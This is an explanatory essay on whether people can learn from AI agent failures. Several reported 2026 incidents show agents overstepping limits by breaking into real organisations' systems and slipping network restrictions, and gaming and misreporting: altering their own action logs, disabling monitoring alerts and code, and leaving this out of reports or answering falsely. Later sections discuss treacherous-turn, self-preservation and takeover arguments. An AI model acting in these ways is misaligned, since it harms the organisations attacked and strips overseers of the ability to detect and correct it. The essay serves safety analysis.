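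The agents' records may be incomplete. METR found that agents had altered the record of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The alterations it found were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed larger ones. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, which seems to conflict with METR's finding unless the two organisations mean different logs. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and there was little sign that they were trying to deceive people, but an altered record could still mislead an investigator who relied on it.

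### Real companies mistaken for simulated ones

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

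The three models involved responded differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it didn't stop for that reason. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems and gave it access to a security company. It had reasoned early on that doing this on the real internet would be unacceptable, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
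- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the company was real, it stopped.

Anthropic sees some sign in these three incidents that newer models behave better, but warns that they are isolated and not a controlled comparison. The newest model also stopped only after it had done harm.

In these cases the models mistook reality for a test and behaved worse. Researchers usually worry about the reverse, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in reality. More realistic tests make it harder for a model to behave well only when tested, but they also make it easier for a model to mistake a real target for part of an exercise. A model that is willing to attack anything it believes is simulated will sooner or later attack a real target.

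Anthropic regards the incidents as mainly a failure of the test set-up, since the models were doing roughly what the exercise asked. That is a reasonable description of the first steps, but it fits Opus 4.7's later behaviour less well, because that model carried on after it had recognised a real company.

### What the number of runs adds

Anthropic's review is unusual in giving the total number of runs. Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The runs did not all offer the same opportunity for failure, since the incidents needed an open connection and usually also a fictional target that the model could not reach. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a Claude model would do when both were present. Four of the six runs also came from a single scenario, so they are weaker evidence about other scenarios than four unrelated incidents would be.

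The rate was far higher in the challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times. Business Standard, in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (2026), reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, or about 8% of them. With so few runs, the true rate for that challenge could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. This is compatible with Anthropic's much lower figure, because the institute repeated one challenge that gave agents the opportunity to take such actions, while Anthropic counted runs from many tests.

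The Hugging Face attack shows why even a large number of runs can mislead. The usual formula for rare events assumes that runs don't affect each other. METR found that of 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Once a few agents had found a way in and told the others, hundreds followed. A developer who ran the same agents in properly separate environments might have seen no attack, and could then have scaled that result up to the full number of agents and still expected none.

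Ordinary safeguards can also make the same model behave very differently. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold, which is reassuring about customers' use of the models.

### How long harmful actions go unnoticed

How quickly people notice a harmful action determines whether they can correct it before it happens again. The table compares cases in which developers or outsiders have described how someone discovered the action.

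| Case (2026) | Setting | Action and real harm | Who noticed | Delay | Correction | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Test | Broke into a company and copied private code | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days for OpenAI | Stopped the test and shut down the main model | Tens of thousands |
| Three organisations, from April | Test | Broke into real systems and obtained credentials and data | Anthropic | Up to about 3 months | Stopped all hacking tests | 141,006, with harm in 6 |
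| Cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June | Research model's coding task | Spent someone else's test tokens, which had no real value | OpenAI | 91 days | Added barriers to direct internet access | Unknown |
| Outside chatbot, 20 September | Training | Got past a network restriction, with no reported damage | OpenAI | At most 5 days | Stopped the run and paused other work | Unknown |
| Monitoring alerts, 3 October | Internal use | Turned off warnings, with no reported harm outside OpenAI | OpenAI | Same day | Automatic reviewer now stops such changes | Unknown |
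| Monitoring code, 6 October | Internal use | Removed monitoring, with no reported harm outside OpenAI | OpenAI | Same day | As above | Unknown |
| Epoch AI's website, 20 October | Outside experiment | Probed a live site for confidential data | Epoch AI | Noticed while agents were active | Moved the agents to a copy of the site | About 40 agents |

The people harmed often did not notice. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had detected the break-in. OpenAI also did not learn until August that one of its agents had gained access in June to a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026).

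An agent's own account is a poor substitute for monitoring. In the wallet case, the model considered whether using the tokens would be unethical, decided that they seemed abandoned and worthless, and did not mention the matter in its final report. Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ* reports that OpenAI found the case only when it extended its monitoring to older records.

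Detection times in the table fell from months in the spring to hours in October. Some of this improvement is probably real, since OpenAI had expanded its monitoring by then, but the table cannot yet include recent cases that take months to detect. If an action on 3 October takes as long to find as the wallet case did, nobody will know about it until January 2027.

Searching more also uncovers more cases. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number could have grown because agents were misbehaving more, because companies were looking harder, or both. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many records were searched.

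The October cases are worrying because the agents interfered with the monitoring. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation. In the first case, a researcher had told an agent not to send messages, to prevent a leak. The agent decided that this instruction also covered the monitor's warnings, so the monitor kept recording but its warnings no longer reached the researcher.

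In the second case, GPT-6 Astra was moving code, and another agent had warned it not to disable the monitoring even briefly. A helper agent removed the monitoring anyway and rewrote a test to confirm that it was absent. Astra left this out of its report and, when asked, gave an answer that OpenAI calls false. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), OpenAI has not concluded that the agents meant to escape oversight. They may have put the task first without understanding what the monitoring was for. Whatever the reason, people are less likely to recognise the next failure when monitoring is removed and its removal is hidden from them.

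It can be hard to move an agent back into a simulation, because an agent that recognises the simulation may leave it. In one case, Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents sought information held by Epoch AI, which runs a mathematics benchmark. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that when the researchers switched the agents to a local copy of Epoch's site, some recognised the substitution and found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not independently confirm this. The instructions pushed the agents unusually hard, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary use.

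### Whether people learn from near misses

Near misses help only if people treat them as warnings. Dillon and Tinsley tested whether people do in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants rated the manager of an unmanned space mission, who made the same decisions in every version of the story. Ratings were about as high when luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong, and lower when the mission had failed. In another, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely storm. Those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to take the risk, although the stated chance of damage was the same.

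A near miss can also make people more cautious. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found this effect when the near miss drew attention to how easily the harm could have happened.

A near miss is partly good news, because something prevented the harm. Suppose engineers estimate that the disk-space agent tries to delete irreplaceable records in one episode out of 10,000. They also estimate that the permission check fails one time in 100, because it failed once in 100 earlier tests. The estimated risk is therefore one in a million per episode. They then run 1,000 episodes, in which the agent makes 20 attempts and the check blocks them all.

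The check now has one failure in 120 tests, so it looks slightly more reliable. But the agent makes an attempt in one episode out of 50, far more often than anyone thought. The new estimate of the risk is

1/50 × 1/120 = 1/6,000

which is about 170 times the old one. Someone who noticed only that the check had worked 20 times in a row would feel safer when the danger had greatly increased. The nuclear industry's precursor analysis guards against this mistake.

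OpenAI's responses in June and July fit the pattern in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments. After the alert of 27 June, staff let the test continue. After they discovered the compromise on 5 July, they repaired the server and restarted testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. The pattern does not prove that harmless outcomes made the staff overconfident. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incidents had not grasped the importance of the message board, so they may have lacked information.

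Both companies did much more once the harm was public. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and it later halted some of its other reinforcement learning. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted some of its training. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning in training and testing, aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI calculates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made that calculation with hindsight, but the rule to pause by default directly addresses the decision of 27 June.

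OpenAI seems to have become more cautious by September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past a network restriction on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training of its most capable models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, this was the second such pause since July. No damage was reported, so OpenAI appears to have acted on a near miss. However, the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer, so earlier and more serious events may have contributed.

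The new system still had gaps in October. Neither of the two monitoring cases reached the highest severity level, so the work did not stop automatically, although OpenAI noticed both the same day. OpenAI has since changed its automatic reviewer to block agents from disabling monitoring, and is building a way to end any task that lacks the required monitoring. Mynavi News reports that OpenAI had already found several cases in which a system went into operation with its monitoring switched off.

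Developers can also turn incidents into tests. In another case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model that had deliberately worked around a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI then built new evaluations from such incidents and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. The optimists recommend this approach, and it should help with similar failures. Yet a model could pass every test based on old failures and still fail in new situations, as one of Uesato and colleagues' humanoids did.

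It is harder to establish whether these corrections address the underlying cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably work. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered neither question, so the public evidence on both comes mainly from OpenAI. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

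Sharing such evidence is still largely voluntary. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, health care and industry have formal systems for reporting near misses as well as accidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, introduced a voluntary scheme with six reports covering the previous six months. Such a scheme can reveal new types of failure, but the company chooses what to investigate and publish, so the number of reports does not measure how often its models fail.

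OpenAI disclosed a clear near miss on 18 November. After its working memory was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist hidden malicious instructions. If so, a fix for one danger created another, which Littlewood and Strigini warned can happen when software is repaired.

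## The argument that a decisive failure would never be observed

People learned about the incidents in 2026 because they were still in a position to investigate them. A decisive failure would take that position away. Some researchers therefore argue that trial and error cannot prevent one, however well it deals with other faults. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training and simulation never give a system a real opportunity to take power from people permanently.
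2. A system that can foresee the result of an action does not need to practise it, and can wait until it expects to succeed.
3. A decisive act that succeeds leaves nobody able to correct the system, so nobody can learn from it.
4. The lesser failures that people see beforehand do not teach them enough to prevent it.

If all four are true, a system that tends to seize power could complete its training with that tendency intact, but this does not establish that any system has the tendency.

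The premises also need separate answers, because an agent could lack the opportunity to cause a decisive failure in training even if it were too simple to plan, and giving an agent that opportunity every day would not ensure that it acted. Shah's point about failed attempts applies only to a system that has to practise. Hardly anyone disputes that a decisive failure would end the chance to learn, so most of the disagreement is about whether enough can be learned from earlier failures.

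### The missing opportunity

In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that developers cannot include a real opportunity to overpower them in training, because they would have to let the system act on it before they could penalise it. Instead, they must train the system while it is too weak to be dangerous and rely on its good behaviour carrying over once it is strong. A system cannot seriously consider overpowering its developers until it believes it could win, so Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only when it is no longer safe to test for them.

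The disk-space agent could lock a thousand simulated administrators out of their servers, and the engineers would restart the simulator and correct the agent. But if the agent behaves differently towards people who can't restart it, the engineers would never see that behaviour in training, because they can restart it throughout.

In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky compared this to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with the billion, because a thief who hopes to get it has good reason to return the ten.

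Developers can try to produce dangerous problems early, in weaker systems, as AISI and Apollo Research do when they tempt agents to misbehave in simulation. Yudkowsky accepts that this helps to the extent that developers predict the later problems, produce them early, and find remedies that still work on a stronger system. He doubts that anyone could do all three for every lethal problem. Doing so for only some of them would still lower the risk, but nobody could say by how much without knowing which problems the developers had missed.

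### Keeping the opportunity from arising

People could also try to ensure that no AI system ever gets the opportunity in reality. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, calls the ability to kill or disempower all humans a "decisive strategic advantage" and distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | Can people prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other agents | Plausibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
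| Coordination | A group of agents could take over together and is able to coordinate | Harder, because people will probably need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Humanity would lose control if enough agents sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still, because stopping agents from communicating is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

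Carlsmith thinks people should work to prevent any single system from being able to take over. If they succeeded, a lone system's attempt to seize power would fail, and people could learn from it. This would restore trial and error for the kind of failure that most takeover stories describe.

The difficulty is restraining a very capable agent. In the online exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, proposed using other machines to do this. He argued that a machine built only to neutralise a dangerous general-purpose one would always win if it had similar computing power. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, suggested that such machines might leave people worse off, because they would be armed and could have faulty objectives.

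Carlsmith also worries that if only powerful AI agents can restrain another powerful agent, all of them together may be able to take over. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to bargain with one another and leave humanity out of the agreement. Carlsmith is less certain, because the agents would need a way to communicate that people could not monitor, and people could use verified tools and AI software that is not an agent for some of the defence. But he thinks it would be difficult to stop highly superintelligent agents from coordinating.

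Agents might not need to agree on anything in advance. Carlsmith points out that a war or natural disaster could improve many systems' chances at once, or one system's attempt could prompt others to join. The attack on Hugging Face was a small example of agents joining something that a few had started, although those agents had a message board. Testing each agent alone would reveal little about this danger, because no single agent has the group's advantage.

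### Acting without practice

In the 2019 debate, Stuart Russell described a very simple agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it finishes, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. The agent's best policy is to press the button. Russell argued that this follows from the mathematics and requires no hatred or survival instinct.

Suppose that fetching the coffee is worth 1 point, that there is a 1% chance the person will switch the agent off first, and that pressing a button would prevent this. The agent can expect 0.99 points if it doesn't press the button and 1 point if it does. An agent that learns by trial and error would have to press the button to discover the difference, and people would see it do so. An agent that can reason from the rules could work out both numbers in advance and press the button the first time it had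 the chance.

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, objected that attacking people would be risky for any robot that was not all-powerful, because people would fight back. To include this risk in the example, let s be the chance that an attack succeeds, and suppose that people shut the agent down if it fails. Attacking is then worth s points on average, so the agent attacks only if s is above 0.99. If s is 0.5, or even 0.98, it fetches the coffee without attacking anyone. Zador's objection is a good reason to expect a weak system to behave well, but it also implies that the good behaviour could end once the system became strong enough.

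The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern the treacherous turn in his 2014 book on superintelligence. In the excerpt published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which self-driving vehicles have fewer accidents and military robots harm fewer bystanders as their software improves. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A laboratory then tests a much more general system in a closed environment, sees its behaviour improve as its intelligence grows, and releases it. The conclusion could be wrong even if all the accident figures were accurate, because the earlier machines failed from lack of skill and the new system would fail for a different reason.

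Bostrom warns against assuming that the system would always try to protect itself. It might accept being shut down if it expected its developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way meant to mislead them into trusting the next system more. However, the system would have to predict very accurately how a group of engineers would interpret its failure, which is much harder than waiting.

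A treacherous turn can happen without deceit. Bostrom's example is a system with the goal of making its sponsor happy. For years it gives helpful answers and earns the sponsor money, because it knows no better way. Then it becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The entry *Treacherous Turn*, in an online reference work, describes a similar case, in which a weak agent cooperates because trade gets it more than anything else could, until it is strong enough to take what it wants.

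Goertzel (2015), a developer of general-purpose AI, responds to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. His alternative to the treacherous turn is known as the "sordid stumble", in which a system with bad values reveals them before it has learned to hide them. The argument is that faking good values should be harder than having them, because a deceptive system can't just act on its values as a sincere one can. It has to pursue its own aims while working out what people expect and keeping its story consistent, so its first attempts should be clumsy. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, has similarly suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to respond.

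This is a reasonable expectation, and current models have often revealed their deception, for example by writing openly about underperforming on purpose. Goertzel and Bostrom disagree largely about how long the clumsy stage would last and how obvious the problem would be. If a system passed through that stage in a few days of training, between two rounds of tests, its developers could miss it. A stumble would also expose a system only if it were pretending. The sponsor's assistant has nothing to hide before it thinks of the electrodes, and it might sensibly ignore any plan to take power until the plan became practical.

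### What a clean record shows

In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Bostrom distrusts tests in a closed environment because both friendly and unfriendly systems have reason to behave well there. An observation can help decide between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. This follows from Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

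Suppose developers think a system may be safe, erratic or opportunistic. An erratic system fails catastrophically in one episode out of 10,000, and an opportunistic one causes harm only when it has a real opportunity to take power. The developers run 100,000 episodes that contain no such opportunity, and nothing goes wrong. The probability that an erratic system would produce this result is (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000045.

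| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a clean record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 1 | 88.9% |
| Erratic | 10% | 0.000045 | 0.0005% |
| Opportunistic | 10% | 1 | 11.1% |

The clean record almost rules out the erratic hypothesis, as the optimists would expect. The opportunistic hypothesis becomes slightly more probable because it gains some of the probability the erratic one lost. The safe hypothesis remains exactly eight times as probable as the opportunistic one, and a billion more episodes of the same kind would not change that ratio.

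Now suppose the developers build a test that imitates a real opportunity to take power. Let c be the chance that an opportunistic system is convinced and makes an attempt. If it makes none, its probability falls from 11.1% to

0.111 × (1 − c) / (0.889 + 0.111 × (1 − c))

The result depends heavily on how convincing the test is.

| Chance c that an opportunistic system makes an attempt | Its probability after one clean test | After ten independent clean tests |
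|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 1.2% | almost zero |

Developers can therefore learn more from one convincing test than from any number of ordinary episodes. If the system makes an attempt during the test, they find out that it is dangerous while they can still act.

The last column assumes that ten tests in the same simulator are independent, which they probably are not. A flaw that reveals one test to the system may reveal all of them. If there is a 10% chance that the system can always recognise this simulator, no number of clean runs in it will bring the probability of opportunism below about 1.2%. Developers also have to estimate c, and current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use.

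A simulation might be more convincing to a system that did not know simulations were possible. An online proposal suggests raising AI systems in simulated worlds without computers, finding a design that makes them behave well, and then using that design in reality. A critic replied that reality would still differ from every simulated world, and that developers could make a mistake when implementing the design. The proposal also does not cover today's language models, which have read a great deal about computers and simulations.

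The philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher sees a deeper problem with the opportunistic hypothesis. His paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares Bostrom's argument with a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists hold that suffering which looks pointless may serve a purpose beyond human understanding, so people cannot conclude that it is pointless. Similarly, if a treacherous turn is possible, people cannot conclude that a system which looks benevolent is benevolent. Danaher argues that this could either show that Bostrom's position is absurd or give people another reason to share Bostrom's concern.

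The example above suggests that the conclusion depends mainly on what people believed beforehand, as with the short reliability tests that Littlewood and Strigini discussed. Someone who had started with a 0.1% probability of opportunism instead of 10%, and added the difference to the probability of safety, would have ended at about 0.11%. Pessimists therefore need a separate reason to take opportunism seriously, such as Russell's point that power is useful for almost any goal, and optimists need a reason to doubt it other than the clean record.

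Some of that evidence could come from inside the network, where the Alignment Research Center hopes to detect systems that are only holding back.

### Whether lesser failures teach enough

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argues that people cannot manage such risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. They have to anticipate the threat and pay to prevent it without having seen it happen.

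Having only one attempt does not make disaster likely, and it is alarming only when there is also a substantial chance of failure. Bostrom counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because some people feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, although scientists now know that it could not have done so. Carlsmith uses the example of opening a bottle of water. If the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker will not learn from the mistake, but hardly anyone worries about this because the chance is so small.

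Yudkowsky says people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a system is capable enough to kill everyone if it is not aligned. In 2022 he wrote that with unlimited retries, researchers would work out the solution within a hundred years. Christiano responded that Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects them to learn a lot.

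Carlsmith agrees that people can learn from failures short of extinction, and suggests they might catch AI systems attempting to take over. He also notes that people sometimes succeed at something complicated on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, generally by practising in less dangerous conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. He thinks the crucial question is whether such practice is possible with AI, especially if a system is trying to hide its motives.

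In the 2019 debate, LeCun argued that developers could change a system's objectives whenever bad effects appeared. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in its app as a criterion. He added that changing an AI system should be easier than changing people, because developers can alter its objectives directly.

Russell drew the opposite lesson from Facebook because the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Bengio was concerned that as systems gained power, mistakes would do more harm and people would have less time to correct them. LeCun's remedy is sensible as long as people can see the bad effect and still control the system. His confidence rests partly on a separate belief that nobody is likely to build an existential threat by accident.

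Yudkowsky answered critics such as Christiano in his 2026 essay, writing that the question is whether people will learn enough beforehand. He said he had never meant that they could learn nothing, and he suggested calling the problem "irretrievability" to avoid the confusion. He illustrated the question with two space missions.

The Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years before its battery began to deteriorate badly. NASA's engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio so that they could fix problems. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive any update that might have repaired the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

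NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, built up during the 11-month flight and caused an explosion when the engine restarted. The engineers had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics, but tests on Earth had not reproduced those 11 months in space closely enough to reveal the problem. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well, and that the step from harmless tests to a system that could kill everyone is much larger.

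The two cases show that experience, careful testing and a way to send corrections do not guarantee success. They are less useful for estimating the chance of failure, because Yudkowsky chose missions that had failed. He says that space probes succeed more often than not when engineers are careful enough.

Commenters on the essay made much the same complaint. Several accepted that there would be a first critical try, but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much of what people learn from weaker systems would carry over. One argued that his historical analogies could not settle how much would. Another thought that NASA could have prevented the Viking error with more care before the launch, so it was not a problem that only the real attempt could reveal.

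One commenter further replied that an AI system might also get only one attempt. In wars, both sides often get a single chance, and one of them still wins. On this view, people would only have to do better than the system they were trying to stop, not avoid every mistake. The commenter also doubted that defeating one attempt would lead people to take lasting precautions against the next.

Others asked what kind of failure was likely. If a system that developers have failed to align will usually cheat on tasks or behave erratically, people will survive most failures and can learn from them. If it will usually seek power, people may not survive most failures. The Bayesian example also depends on which kind of failure is likely, and the answer matters more for estimating the risk than any story about a spacecraft.

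Surviving one critical try would not end the danger either, since developers would go on building more capable systems. Suppose the risks are independent and the first such system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a decisive failure, the next 1 in 101, the next 1 in 102, and so on. The chance of getting through the first 99 systems without a decisive failure is then 50%, and it falls towards zero as more are built. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves with each system, the total risk never exceeds 2%. People therefore have to learn enough from each system to reduce the risk from the next one quickly, and slow, steady improvement may not be enough.

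### Failures that nobody recognises

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that people may fail to learn even from problems that occur in front of them. He imagines a software executive who rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The easiest way to earn the reward is to stop the software from reporting errors. Customers still have the same problems, but the executive no longer sees them.

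Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same defect. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more common. This removes faults that the judges notice, but it also favours answers whose faults they overlook, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

Armstrong made a related argument when he proposed the shopkeeper game. Suppose an agent can collect crystals faster by being rude to other agents, and the shopkeeper resets any agent whose rudeness he detects. The most successful agents will then be rude in ways he can't see. If this continues long enough, it may produce agents that are very good at concealment before any of them has a dangerous goal.

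In other cases, nobody knows what to look for. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for use at home. The generator works perfectly and its owner publishes the plans, without asking whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but its effects on people emerged only after decades of large-scale use. A fast simulator could cover those decades in hours, but it would reveal the harm only if its builders already knew to include the effects of lead on the brain.

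One critic of Wentworth's argument objected that human feedback fixes some problems while hiding others, so it might still fix enough of them. Wentworth replied that companies would correct the obvious faults anyway because their customers would complain. He argued that extra research on human feedback would matter only in the few cases where those corrections fell just short. Wentworth put the probability that repeated correction would fail to align very advanced AI close to 100%, but the critic thought his examples did not come close to justifying that confidence.

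Another commenter framed the problem as how many corrections people can make before a mistake becomes irreversible. If AI advances very suddenly, they may not get to make any. Slower progress gives them more attempts, but they still have a deadline, and the systems they are trying to correct keep changing as they become more capable.
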